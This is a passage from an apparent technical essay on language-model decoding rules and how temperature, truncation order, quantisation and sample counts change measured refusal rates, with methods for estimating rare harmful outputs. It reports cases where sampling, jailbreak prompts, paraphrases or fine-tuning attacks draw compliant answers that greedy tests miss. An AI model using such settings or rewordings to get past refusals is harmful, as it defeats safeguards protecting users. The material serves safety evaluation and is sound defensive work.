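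Most makers of reasoning models advise users to avoid low temperatures and usually recommend values between 0.6 and 1 (*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 2026). In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) followed the recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were T = 0.6, a nucleus of 0.95 and k = 20. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to make a test repeatable may therefore be testing a reasoning model at a setting its maker advises against, and some apparent failures may be repetition loops.

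### When the most probable output is empty

Beam search usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding, but a more thorough search can make the text worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable output of a translation model for each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once it became less probable than a finished one.

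For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable German translation was empty. Exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3 because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and so avoided many of the bad translations that the model rated most probable.

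Length explains much of this. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is about 0.0008. An empty output is more probable if the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.001 at the start, although sampling would produce it only once in a thousand tries. A common correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.36 for the translation and −6.9 for the empty output. On about half of the test sentences, this correction raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 that beam search scored without it.

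A perfect model could have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Occasionally, the training data contain one of ten bad texts instead. If this happens more than about 8 times in 10³⁰, each bad text is more probable than any single good one. Exact search would then always return a bad text, while sampling would almost never return one.

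Yoshida and colleagues also identified the most probable reply to each of 1,000 instructions for LLaMA-7B and two fine-tuned versions of it. This reply was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the base model, compared with 16% and 7.7% with the fine-tuned versions. The non-empty replies often just repeated the prompt. However, when the researchers required a particular length in translation and story models, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a full sentence. The single most probable reply to an open-ended request may therefore be a poor guide to what a model usually writes.

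### How small chances add up

Sampling from the full distribution mostly avoids loops and empty replies, but it can draw a bad token at any step. If the chance of that is 1% per step, the probability of at least one bad token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At 0.1% per step, it is 18%. Even at 0.01%, a reasoning model that writes 30,000 tokens has a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad token.

None of the bad tokens needs to be likely. If 50,000 tokens each have a probability of 2 in 10 million, together they have a 1% chance. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain this tail as a hedge against the heavy penalty that likelihood training puts on omissions. They describe the model's prediction as a mixture:

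p_model = λ × p_true + (1 − λ) × q

Here q is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Truncation is meant to remove the part that comes from q.

A bad token can also spoil the text after it, because the model must continue from a context unlike any in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Its text turned to nonsense as soon as it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training. In neural models, the signs of this failure are invented words, abrupt changes of subject and strings of unrelated words. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled an article about stranded whales from GPT-2, it included an animal called the "umidauda".

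### Where to cut the tail

Because k is fixed, top-k sampling can keep too few tokens or too many. Suppose 1,000 tokens would fit equally well and share 95% of the probability. With k = 40, top-k discards 960 of them, and the text becomes bland. Now suppose one token is right and has a probability of 96%, while the next 39 are poor and share 3%. Top-k keeps all 39, and about one draw in 33 will pick one of them.

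A nucleus of 0.95 keeps the 1,000 good tokens in the first case and only the right one in the second. Min-p with b = 0.1 does the same if the remaining probability is spread thinly. The advantage over top-k may be small if k is well chosen. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 on a combined measure of quality and variety, while top-k scored 0.94 with k = 640 and 0.19 with k = 40.

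Nucleus sampling can also remove good tokens. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96% after "My name", so a nucleus of 0.95 excludes everything else, including "was". Min-p would do the same at its recommended settings, because its cutoff would be at least 4.8% and no other token can have more than 4%. Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling, which removes a token only if its probability is below both a small fixed threshold and one that depends on the entropy. Noarov and colleagues give a way to choose a new k at each step. Its simplest form keeps adding tokens while each one raises the total probability kept by more than a set proportion. The versions they tested performed about as well as ordinary top-k on open-ended writing and mathematics.

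Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved when a probability cutoff will remove every invalid token, meaning one that never occurs at that point in real text. Suppose the model never underestimates the log-probability of a valid token by more than δ. The valid tokens then have a total probability of at least exp(−δ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for any invalid token. Removing every token with a probability at or below 1 − exp(−δ) therefore removes all the invalid ones.

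With δ = 0.1, this guarantee requires a cutoff of 9.5%, which would remove most good tokens wherever many words fit. It also doesn't exclude harmful words. An abusive word that people do write in a given context is valid in this sense, so truncation is not designed to remove it.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other rules, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it did not support the claim that min-p produced better and more varied text.

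The original human study compared min-p with nucleus sampling and plain sampling, but the first version of the paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each alternative on quality and variety at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons, but after they corrected for multiple tests, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3. The original analysis had pooled all the settings, including one where nucleus sampling used p = 0.1, which makes it almost greedy. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a second study in which, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p did better mainly at settings where every rule scored below its best.

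Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 31 temperatures and up to six cutoffs per rule. Trying more settings gives a rule more chances of a high score, so they compared the best results from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was generally no better than the others, although it scored higher for two of 12 models with a different prompt format.

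I find the criticism of the general claim convincing. The re-analysis doesn't show that the rules are equivalent, since a study with 53 raters could miss small differences, and school mathematics is a poor test of variety. Min-p still has a plausible use at very high temperatures, where nucleus sampling keeps many poor tokens, but there is little reason to expect it to produce better text at ordinary temperatures.

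### What comparisons on newer models show

The best decoding rule depends on the task. Shi and colleagues compared 14 rules on Llama 2 and other models, choosing the best settings for each rule and dataset. With the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, beam search solved 17.2% of GSM8K maths problems, nucleus sampling 13.0% and top-k 9.1%. When the task was to continue news articles, however, greedy decoding scored 40 out of 100 for similarity to human text, and nucleus sampling scored 95.

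The chat version depends less on the decoding rule, and solved 28.8%, 24.3% and 24.4% of the GSM8K problems with the same three rules. The differences between rules also shrank as models grew. Sampling also lets a user draw several answers and take the most common one. With 20 samples per problem, this raised the chat model's score to about 37%, higher than it scored with a single answer from any deterministic rule.

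Shi and colleagues also conclude that deterministic rules tend to produce fewer false statements, though their figures support this only weakly. In biographies written by the chat model, 47.8% of the individual facts were correct with beam search, but greedy decoding (44.7%) did no better than nucleus sampling (44.8%).

Decoding settings that work well for one model or task may not work well for another. When Shi and colleagues used one temperature for every task, average performance fell by 11.6% for the base model and 3.9% for the chat model. Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Decoded*, likewise found that the best settings vary between models and tasks. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2025), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, propose comparing truncation rules by the variety they allow and the risk they introduce at each step, so that the comparison depends less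 on the particular settings and examples chosen. Until such measures are standard, a ranking of decoding rules is good evidence only for models and tasks like those in the comparison.

### Bias and toxicity

A decoding rule can strengthen a bias in the model's probabilities. Suppose a model continues a sentence about a surgeon with "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%. Greedy decoding produces "he" every time. Sampling at a temperature of 2 lowers "he" to 55%, but no temperature makes "she" more likely than "he".

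A decoding rule's effect on toxicity depends on how probable toxic words are in context. Truncation removes a slur that is an unlikely continuation. After a hostile opening, however, the slur may be the most probable token, and greedy decoding would then write it every time. A low temperature is therefore not always safer, and a toxicity test should include both hostile and non-hostile openings at the settings people will use.

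Gu and colleagues measured how decoding settings affect a simpler bias in choices that should be random. They asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2, the nucleus from 0.1 to 1 and k from 10 to no limit, but no setting produced choices that passed a statistical test for uniformity. Raising the temperature to as high as 10 also failed, and caused many malformed answers.

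Such a bias can matter for security. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew how often each server was actually chosen could expect to succeed 75% of the time if the choices were even, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against these models. These results are a reason not to rely on temperature to correct a bias that comes from training, though social bias may respond differently to decoding settings.

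### Why greedy output can vary between runs

Greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt, even though it makes no random draws. Computers round numbers when they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

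A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences in the logits are usually tiny and matter only when the two highest logits are almost equal. But once a different token is chosen, every later prediction starts from a different context, and the two outputs can diverge completely. If the chosen token changes at one position in 1,000, two runs will differ in about 18% of 200-token replies and in more than 99% of 5,000-token replies. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the variation does not come from the random draws.

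A single greedy run can therefore mislead a tester. A harmful reply may not appear again, or a model may seem to improve after an update when only the server load has changed. To make a result easier to check, a tester can save the full output and record the prompt, decoding settings, model version, software, hardware and number format. Repeating the run shows how stable the result is. Pipis and colleagues, for example, collected 20 responses to each problem even at a temperature of 0.

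## Testing refusals at the settings people will use

A refusal test measures a model together with a decoding rule, so a good result under one rule may not hold under another. Suppose a model has received a harmful request and is about to write its first token. Two tokens that would open a refusal have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06, two that would open a compliant answer have 0.03 and 0.008, and a token that makes no sense there has 0.002. The table shows the percentage of responses that would open in each way.

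| Rule | Refusal | Compliance | Stray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 0.7 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 96.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 79.5 | 17.5 | 3.0 |
| T = 2, then top-p 0.95 | 82.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who used only greedy decoding would report no compliance, while a user sampling at T = 2 would get a compliant opening about once in six tries. These figures cover only the first token. A response can start helpfully and then refuse, or start with a warning and then comply, so the probability that the whole response is harmful may be higher or lower.

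### Whether temperature or truncation comes first

The last two rows of the table use the same model and settings, but one gives 18% compliance and the other gives none because the program applies temperature and truncation in a different order. If it truncates first, the two refusal tokens add up to 96%, so the nucleus contains no compliant tokens. Raising the temperature afterwards only changes the odds between the two refusals. If the program applies the temperature first, the refusals add up to just 79.5%, and the nucleus has to include both compliant tokens to reach 95%. Truncation then removes only the stray token, which slightly increases compliance, from 17.5% to 18%.

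The order of temperature and truncation makes no difference to top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it matters for min-p. With b = 0.1, truncating first leaves only the main refusal token. Applying T = 2 first also keeps one compliant token, and compliance is 12.7%.

Both orders are in use. Hugging Face's Transformers library and the vLLM server have applied temperature first, whereas llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, has by default applied it last. Defaults can change between versions, but a tester can check the order by setting the nucleus to 0.95 and the temperature very high, then repeatedly running a prompt after which one token has a probability of about 97%. If the program truncates first, every run produces the same token, but if it applies temperature first, other tokens soon appear.

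### What happens to refusals as temperature rises

Several studies report that models become less safe at higher temperatures. In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models from the Qwen and Llama 2 families on risky English prompts. They varied temperature, top-k and top-p one at a time, keeping the other two at their defaults. Safety fell as temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, and as top-p increased. As top-k increased, safety fell at first and then levelled off.

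However, they scored only the prompts that each model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so the score could only go down. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely under greedy decoding. With sampling, four of those replies become harmful, and four of the 20 harmful replies become safe. The model still answers 80 prompts safely, but a score based on the original 80 falls from 100% to 95%.

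*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled five responses to each prompt from reasoning models. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 series, the share of prompts with five safe responses fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing p or k had little effect. This strict measure can fall even when the average rate of harmful responses stays the same. At an average rate of 10%, 90% of prompts pass if the same tenth of prompts always get harmful responses, but only 59% pass if every response to every prompt has a 10% chance of being harmful.

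Their comparison of greedy decoding with each model's recommended sampling settings gave a different result. Across 12 models and two prompt sets, the average share of safe responses was higher with sampling in 16 of 24 cases. The greedy runs used the full prompt sets and the sampled runs used small subsets, so the two figures for a model are not strictly comparable. Still, they give no reason to think greedy decoding is safer for these models.

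The increase in risk seems to be steepest at high temperatures and on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a refusal. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning, then varied the decoding settings for two of the trained models. The attack success rate rose with temperature, and on a set of jailbreak prompts it rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Raising p and k had milder effects. GPT-4o-mini judged these responses, and it tends to mark too many as successful attacks. When the researchers compared four judges, the majority disagreed with about 23% of the successes GPT-4o-mini reported.

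Studies of lower temperatures have found smaller effects or none. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench*, a test of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, and ran 56 models on it, mostly at T = 0.7 because commercial chat services sample by default. They then retested six of the models with greedy decoding.

| Model | Complied at T = 0.7 | Complied with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
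| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 65% |

Xie and colleagues concluded that greedy decoding made no significant difference. Based on the first-token example, sampling should increase compliance in models that mostly refuse and reduce it in models that mostly comply. But the four models that mostly refuse complied slightly less with sampling, and the other two complied slightly more. The largest gap, 5 points, is about 22 instructions, so some of these differences may be noise. Tokens after the first may also matter more than the example allows.

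Other parts of the set-up had larger effects on the same test. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that stressed safety reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance from 22% to 9%. Leaving out the special markers that normally surround a user's message raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from 14% to 44%.

The effect of temperature can also depend on the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on harmless instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, saved 150 model versions in all, and tested them on the SORRY-Bench instructions at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama versions always complied more on average at 0.7, but the Mistral versions showed no discernible difference.

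Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily, so a researcher who had fine-tuned only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, the compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. The runs at temperature 0.7 also used min-p with b = 0.1, which would remove both compliant tokens in the first-token example, so the test may understate how often the models would comply under plain sampling at that temperature.

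A high temperature can also make a model look safer by making its text worse. Suppose the stray probability of 0.002 in the example is spread over 50,000 tokens instead of one. This changes nothing at T = 1. At T = 2, 87% of responses open with a stray token and only 2.3% with a compliant one, which is fewer than at T = 1. This may help explain a result in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on direct harmful requests. Compliance was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1, the highest temperature in the study. Larsen suggests that less coherent responses may have failed to engage with the request.

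These results do not support a general rule that sampling is less safe than greedy decoding. The evidence that sampling adds risk is stronger at temperatures near or above 1 and on jailbreak prompts. Between 0 and 0.7, the average effect is so small that the choice of model, seed or prompt set can hide it.

### How a steady average hides changing decisions

Suppose a test has only two prompts. The model assigns a 90% probability to refusal and 10% to compliance on the first, and the reverse on the second. Greedy decoding refuses the first every time and complies with the second every time, so the average compliance rate is 50%. Sampling at T = 1 gives compliance rates of 10% and 90%, which also average 50%. But over five samples, each prompt has a 41% chance of producing both a refusal and a compliant answer. Someone who reads only the average would see no change, although a user can now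 get a harmful answer to the first prompt by asking again.

Larsen measured these changes with 876 prompts, four temperatures from 0 to 1, and five random seeds at each temperature. This gave 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. A language model acting as judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts whose responses did not all receive the same label.

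| Model | Five runs at T = 0 | Five runs at T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a hedged answer, which matters less than a change from refusal to full compliance. The average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as compliance.

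The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. A single flip rate for a mixed set of prompts may therefore reflect the share of borderline requests in the set more than the model's behaviour on the most dangerous ones.

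Some flips come from the judge. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text in all five runs for 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the identical responses differently for nine of those prompts. For Llama this happened with one prompt out of 643. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 were therefore measurement errors. Others came from the small numerical differences that can make greedy decoding vary between runs.

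*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. The study tested nine models in 161 configurations, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 responses. For vulnerable models, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% at T = 1, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

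That 53% isn't directly comparable with Larsen's figures, because a flip rate depends on how many responses the tester collects. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a different label each time, it will flip in about 23% of tests with five samples and 64% of tests with 20. The flip rate also depends on the number of labels, since three labels allow more ways to flip than two.

Testing a request at many settings gives a model more chances to produce a harmful response, even if the settings themselves make no difference. *Q-resafe* (2025) collected 49 responses per request, each with a different combination of temperature, top-p and top-k. If the chance of a harmful response were 5% at every setting, 49 tries would still produce at least one about 92% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the answer was safe at a temperature of 0.9 but unsafe at 0.7. A lower temperature therefore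 does not guarantee a safer response, but a single response at each setting cannot show that the temperature caused the change. To separate the effect of the setting from the effect of trying again, a tester needs repeated samples at each setting.

### How many samples a refusal test needs

Larsen also estimated how often a short test gives the same label as a longer one. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the short test's label with the most common label among all five responses at each temperature.

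| Temperature | One sample per prompt | Three samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| T = 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| T = 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten if the test combines several temperatures. The 98.7% for greedy decoding means that greedy runs mostly agree with one another, but it doesn't measure how well they predict what users will get at T = 1.

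Those sample sizes are enough to find the most common label, but a safety tester may also want to detect less common harmful responses. If a prompt produces a harmful response 20% of the time, the most common label is still "refusal", and three samples would all miss the harmful response in 51% of tests.

In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of prompt and model (13% of the total) had at least one fully compliant response. Among these, the median number of tries a user should expect before getting one was only two. However, 20 responses would usually miss a prompt with a 1% chance of compliance. A 95% chance of seeing such a prompt succeed at least once requires about 300 responses, and rarer risks can require thousands.

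### When a model keeps refusing but its probabilities change

Greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first, so a large change in the other probabilities can go unnoticed. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* reports a case of this with Booster, a defence that developers apply during safety training to keep a model safe if someone later fine-tunes it on harmful examples. After such an attack, the defended model looked safe under greedy decoding but proved unsafe under sampling. Refusal tokens still ranked first, but probability had moved from them to compliant tokens.

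In the first-token example, suppose an attack changes the two refusal probabilities to 0.45 and 0.05, the two compliant ones to 0.30 and 0.18, and the stray one to 0.02. Greedy decoding still picks a refusal every time, so a greedy test would give the model the same perfect score before and after the attack. But sampling at T = 1 picks a compliant opening 48% of the time, up from 3.8%.

Cross-entropy training makes this kind of change easy to produce because it raises the probability of the tokens in the harmful examples, whether or not they become the most likely choice. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* attributes Booster's failure to penalising changes token by token over a single training step, which misses a gradual shift over many steps. Its proposed remedy, applied during fine-tuning, tracks the shift over the whole attack and consistently reduced harmful output under sampling.

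A tester with access to a model's probabilities can look for such a shift without drawing many samples, by totaling the probabilities of known refusal openings and of known compliance openings before and after fine-tuning. A rise in the compliance total is a warning even if every greedy response is still a refusal. Some first tokens, such as "I", can begin either kind of response, so the totals can only suggest where to sample more. The comparison is useful after any fine-tuning, since Fraser and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made their models substantially less safe.

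### Testing compressed models

Many people run a quantised version of a model, which stores its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and speed up generation. The rounding slightly changes the logits, which could make sampling riskier even where greedy output stays the same. In the original first-token example, lowering the main refusal token's logit by 1 leaves it ranked first but raises compliance at T = 1 from 3.8% to 8.8%.

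Prasad and Pal tested for this by running their models at 16, 8 and 4 bits at each temperature. Quantisation usually did little harm. For seven of the nine models, the attack success rate was no higher at 4 bits than at 16. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The combined effect of high temperature and quantisation was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that rounding does not usually push probability towards compliance as it does in the example.

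The result may not apply to other kinds of compression. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the key–value cache, which stores calculations so that a model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. They tested 11 models on 1,894 prompts and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so an ordinary quality check would probably have missed the problem. Developers who serve a compressed model should repeat the refusal test on that version, at the temperatures people will use.

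### What a test report should state

Fraser and colleagues advise testing every generation setting that users can choose, including extreme combinations. For a chat service with fixed settings, this may mean one configuration. If anyone can download the model's weights, users control every setting, and a tester can cover only a selection. A reasonable selection includes greedy decoding, the recommended settings, plain sampling at T = 1, and the highest temperature at which the model still writes coherent text.

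The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Larsen's study provides most of the examples below.

| Item | What to state | Example from Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and any quantisation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Prompt format | System prompt and chat template | No system prompt, default template |
| Decoding | Temperature, truncation, their order and the maximum length | T = 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, no top-p or top-k, 512 tokens |
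| Computing | Software, hardware and batch size | vLLM 0.6.3, Nvidia A100, batches of 32 |
| Repetition | Seeds and samples per prompt at each setting | Seeds 42 to 46, one response each |
| Judge | Model, instructions, labels and temperature | Claude 3.5 Haiku, three labels, T = 1 |
| Results | Compliance rate and flip rate at each temperature | Flip rate for Llama of 5.1% at T = 0 and 23.6% at T = 1 |

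The judge's labels need to be checked against human labels. Xie and colleagues compared judges on a scale where 100% is perfect agreement with people and 0% is the agreement expected by chance. Matching refusal phrases scored 37%, and a small language model they had trained for the task scored 81%. The trained model still made systematic mistakes. It could label a harmful answer a refusal if the answer ended with a disclaimer, or label a harmless answer compliance if it was laid out as a list.

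A label of "complied" also does not measure how harmful a response could be. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a model asked for political insults replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as compliance. Where possible, testers should score the severity of non-refusals and count incoherent ones separately.

Evaluators should calculate any margin of error using prompts rather than individual responses as the independent units, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Five responses to each of 100 prompts should not count as 500 independent tests. Evaluators should report the flip rate with the number of samples and labels used to calculate it and a list of the prompts whose results changed. Those prompts are good candidates for further sampling, though a prompt that produced only refusals in a short test may still have a small chance of producing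 a harmful response.

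## Estimating the risk over many samples

A refusal test will almost never detect a harmful response that appears once in a million tries. If every query carried that risk, a service that answers a billion queries a day would still produce about a thousand harmful responses daily. Post-training makes harmful responses rare but does not rule them out, so anyone judging a widely used model needs to know how rare they are.

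Let q be the harmful-output probability, meaning the chance that a single sampled response to one fixed prompt, at one decoding setting, is harmful. If n responses are independent draws, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The expected number of harmful responses in n queries is nq, where q is the probability that a single response is harmful. With q at one in a million and a million queries, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. The two figures differ because 26% of runs of a million queries contain two or more harmful responses and 37% contain none.

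A tester learns very little about a small q from one response per prompt. Suppose a test has 300 prompts, each with a q of one in a thousand. A tester who samples one response to each has a 74% chance of seeing nothing harmful, but a user who sends any one of those prompts a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

### What 10,000 samples per prompt reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this on five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, they collected one greedy response and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. A small judge model scored every response for harm. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

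| Model | Greedy, one response | T = 1, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share rose steadily as the number of samples grew, so the switch from greedy decoding to sampling cannot explain all of the increase. The ranking of the models also changed. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had responded harmfully to more.

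These percentages count requests rather than responses, so a request that produced one harmful response in 10,000 counts the same as one that produced 5,000. To compare the two, an evaluator needs to estimate q for each.

### Estimating a small probability with fewer samples

When q, the probability of a harmful response, is small, estimating it by plain sampling takes many samples. If q is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples contain one harmful response on average, and the estimate will often be zero or double the true value. Reducing the typical error to about 10% takes around 100 harmful responses, or about a million samples for a single prompt.

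Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing responses from a second model, the proposal, which produces harmful responses more often. The evaluator then corrects for the difference. Write p(x) for the probability of response x under the original model and r(x) for its probability under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Then

q = Σₓ p(x) h(x) = Σₓ r(x) × [p(x) / r(x)] × h(x)

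The second sum is an average over responses from the proposal, with each harmful response weighted by p(x)/r(x). The evaluator can estimate it by sampling k responses from the proposal, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by k.

Suppose the proposal is harmful 20% of the time, and each harmful response is 2,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the original model. Among 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million responses to get the same error.

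The correction works only if the proposal can produce every harmful response the original model can. If truncation removed a token from the proposal but not from the original, responses containing that token would never appear in the sample, and reweighting could not account for them. Angell and colleagues avoid this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal. Both p(x) and r(x) must also reflect the decoding settings in use.

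Even with shared support, a single estimate can be far off if the weights vary widely. Suppose a few harmful responses are equally likely under the proposal and the original, so their weight is 1. Most sets of 500 samples would miss them, and the estimate would be too low. Including just one would add 1/500 to the estimate, 20 times the true probability in the example. So a proposal that produces harmful responses more often is not always better, because it may also be less like the original. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal q, and one sample would give the exact answer, but nobody can build that proposal without already being able to draw the original's harmful responses efficiently.

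Angell and colleagues tried a range of proposals on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that came closest to this ideal. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They found similar savings for sycophancy and hallucination on ordinary prompts, and saved more where the behaviour was rarer.

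The method is harder to check for the rarest responses. An ordinary estimate of 0.1% from 10,000 samples is based on about ten harmful responses, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests that had produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries. One of the paper's estimates is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by plain sampling.

Rewording a request can change the risk by more than any of these estimation errors. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 1 in a million for the original wording to 19% for the riskiest paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gaps, but plain sampling confirmed that they were real. With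 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest paraphrases. So a precise estimate of q for one wording can be a poor guide to the risk when people ask for the same thing in other words.

Importance sampling in this form needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts computation towards the partial responses that look most likely to end in the rare event. In methods of this kind, one of these responses might be split into ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight, so that the copying doesn't inflate the estimate. The evaluator still needs a way to tell early which partial responses are likely to end in the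 event.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A test of 1,000 prompts is unlikely to include one as risky as the riskiest of the next million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest risk among those million prompts from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

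They first convert each prompt's q into a score, s = −ln(−ln q), which is higher for riskier prompts. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which means that the share of prompts scoring above s eventually shrinks exponentially:

ln(share above s) = c − d × s

A straight line through the ten highest scores gives c and d. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds has a share of 1/n, so it equals (c + ln n)/d. Converting the score back into a probability gives

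−ln qₙ = e^(−c/d) × n^(−1/d)

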